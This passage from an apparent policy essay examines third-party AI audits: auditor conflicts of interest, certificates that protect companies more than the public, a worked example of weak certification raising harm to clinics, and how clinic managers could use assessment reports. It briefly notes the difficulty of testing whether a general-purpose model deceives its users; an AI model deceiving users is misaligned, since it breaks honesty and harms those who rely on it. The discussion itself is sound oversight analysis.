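Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the Accord under a headline about its "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her company would benefit if the government accepted only accredited auditors. Her question is still a good one, because many assessors are small and can come to depend on the AI companies they evaluate, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out.

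Even expert assessors with access to private material may be unable to confirm a developer's claims. Suppose a developer reports that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm. An assessor might find no way to rule out hidden faults in the models, and agree that the risk is low only because the models aren't yet capable enough to do much damage. An adopter who read only "low risk" wouldn't know that the conclusion might no longer hold when a more capable model came out.

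The assessor might also see examples of weak monitoring that the developer had left out of the public version of its report. A county adviser who had only the public version would then have too favourable an impression. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) describes a related difficulty: people inside a company have the best access to its systems but are the least independent.

### Do audits mainly protect companies?

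The Center for Democracy and Technology supports outside assessment but warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A company can choose an easy test, pass it, and show the certificate to customers and regulators. If someone is later harmed and sues, the company can say it followed accepted practice. A law that gave certified companies extra protection from lawsuits would make the certificate more valuable to them, even if the test was poor.

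A weak certificate can leave more clinics with unsafe tools. Suppose 100 clinics would buy an AI product without a certificate, and 20% of products are unsafe, so 20 clinics get an unsafe one. A pass from the poor reviewer described at the start lowers the risk only to 18%. If the certificate reassures enough doctors to double sales, 36 of the 200 clinics that buy will get an unsafe product, 16 more than without the certificate. A pass from the better reviewer lowers the risk to 7.7%, so with 200 sales only about 15 clinics would get an unsafe product.

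Whether an assessment helps people therefore depends on what it can detect. The Center's warnings imply that assessors have to look at the most important ways harm could arise, and at the harms that matter most to the people affected, even when other things are easier to test. They also imply that the rules have to cover the tools organisations really use. The Center cites New York City's law on hiring software, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did.

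A test also has to measure what it is supposed to measure, which the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls notoriously difficult. It adds that assessors can't easily predict how people will use a system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Some of this is easier for a farm chatbot, because agronomists agree that crop loss is a harm to avoid and extension agents know what farmers ask. It is much harder to agree on a test for whether a general-purpose model will deceive its users.

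Companies can reply that some protection is necessary, because an outside assessment costs money, exposes faults and may give evidence to people who sue. Few would volunteer if they got nothing in return. Assessments also create a record, and the Center for Democracy and Technology notes that even a company's assessment of itself leaves documents that others can examine later. Without an assessment, a court might find no written record of what the company knew.

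This reply justifies some reward for companies that submit to a real test, but not for the certificate alone. A law could offer protection only if the company published the results, gave the assessor full access and reported later changes to the product. It could withdraw the protection if the company had hidden a fault. Kim and colleagues also worry about organisations that go through an assessment for show, and suggest studying whether publishing the reports regularly would help.

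### What a clinic manager could do with the report

Suppose the manager of a two-doctor clinic receives a Carnegie Mellon report that rates the clinic's note-taking software 3. She learns that the software meets baseline expectations, but not how often it leaves an allergy out of a patient's notes. The assessor may have seen that figure, but the report template turns the evidence into grades, and she can't work out the figure from a grade of "intermediate".

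She would learn more from a sentence such as "in 1,000 consultations, it left out an allergy 12 times". She could compare that rate with another product's, or decide that a doctor must check the allergies in every note. A certificate marked only "pass" gives her even less information than the grades do.

An adviser could spend a day reading the full report and translating it into a single page for all the clinics that use the software. The page would state which version the assessor tested, on what kinds of patients, what the software most often got wrong and who paid for the test. At $200 an hour, that day would cost $1,600, or about $3 per clinic if 500 clinics split the cost. Two health organisations have planned certification for clinics themselves, and the certifiers could then check that someone at each clinic had read the page and acted on it.

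The adviser would need to know when a vendor changed its model. Reporting changes to her could be a condition of keeping the vendor's certificate, and she could run a short set of test questions each month to check for changes a vendor forgot to report.
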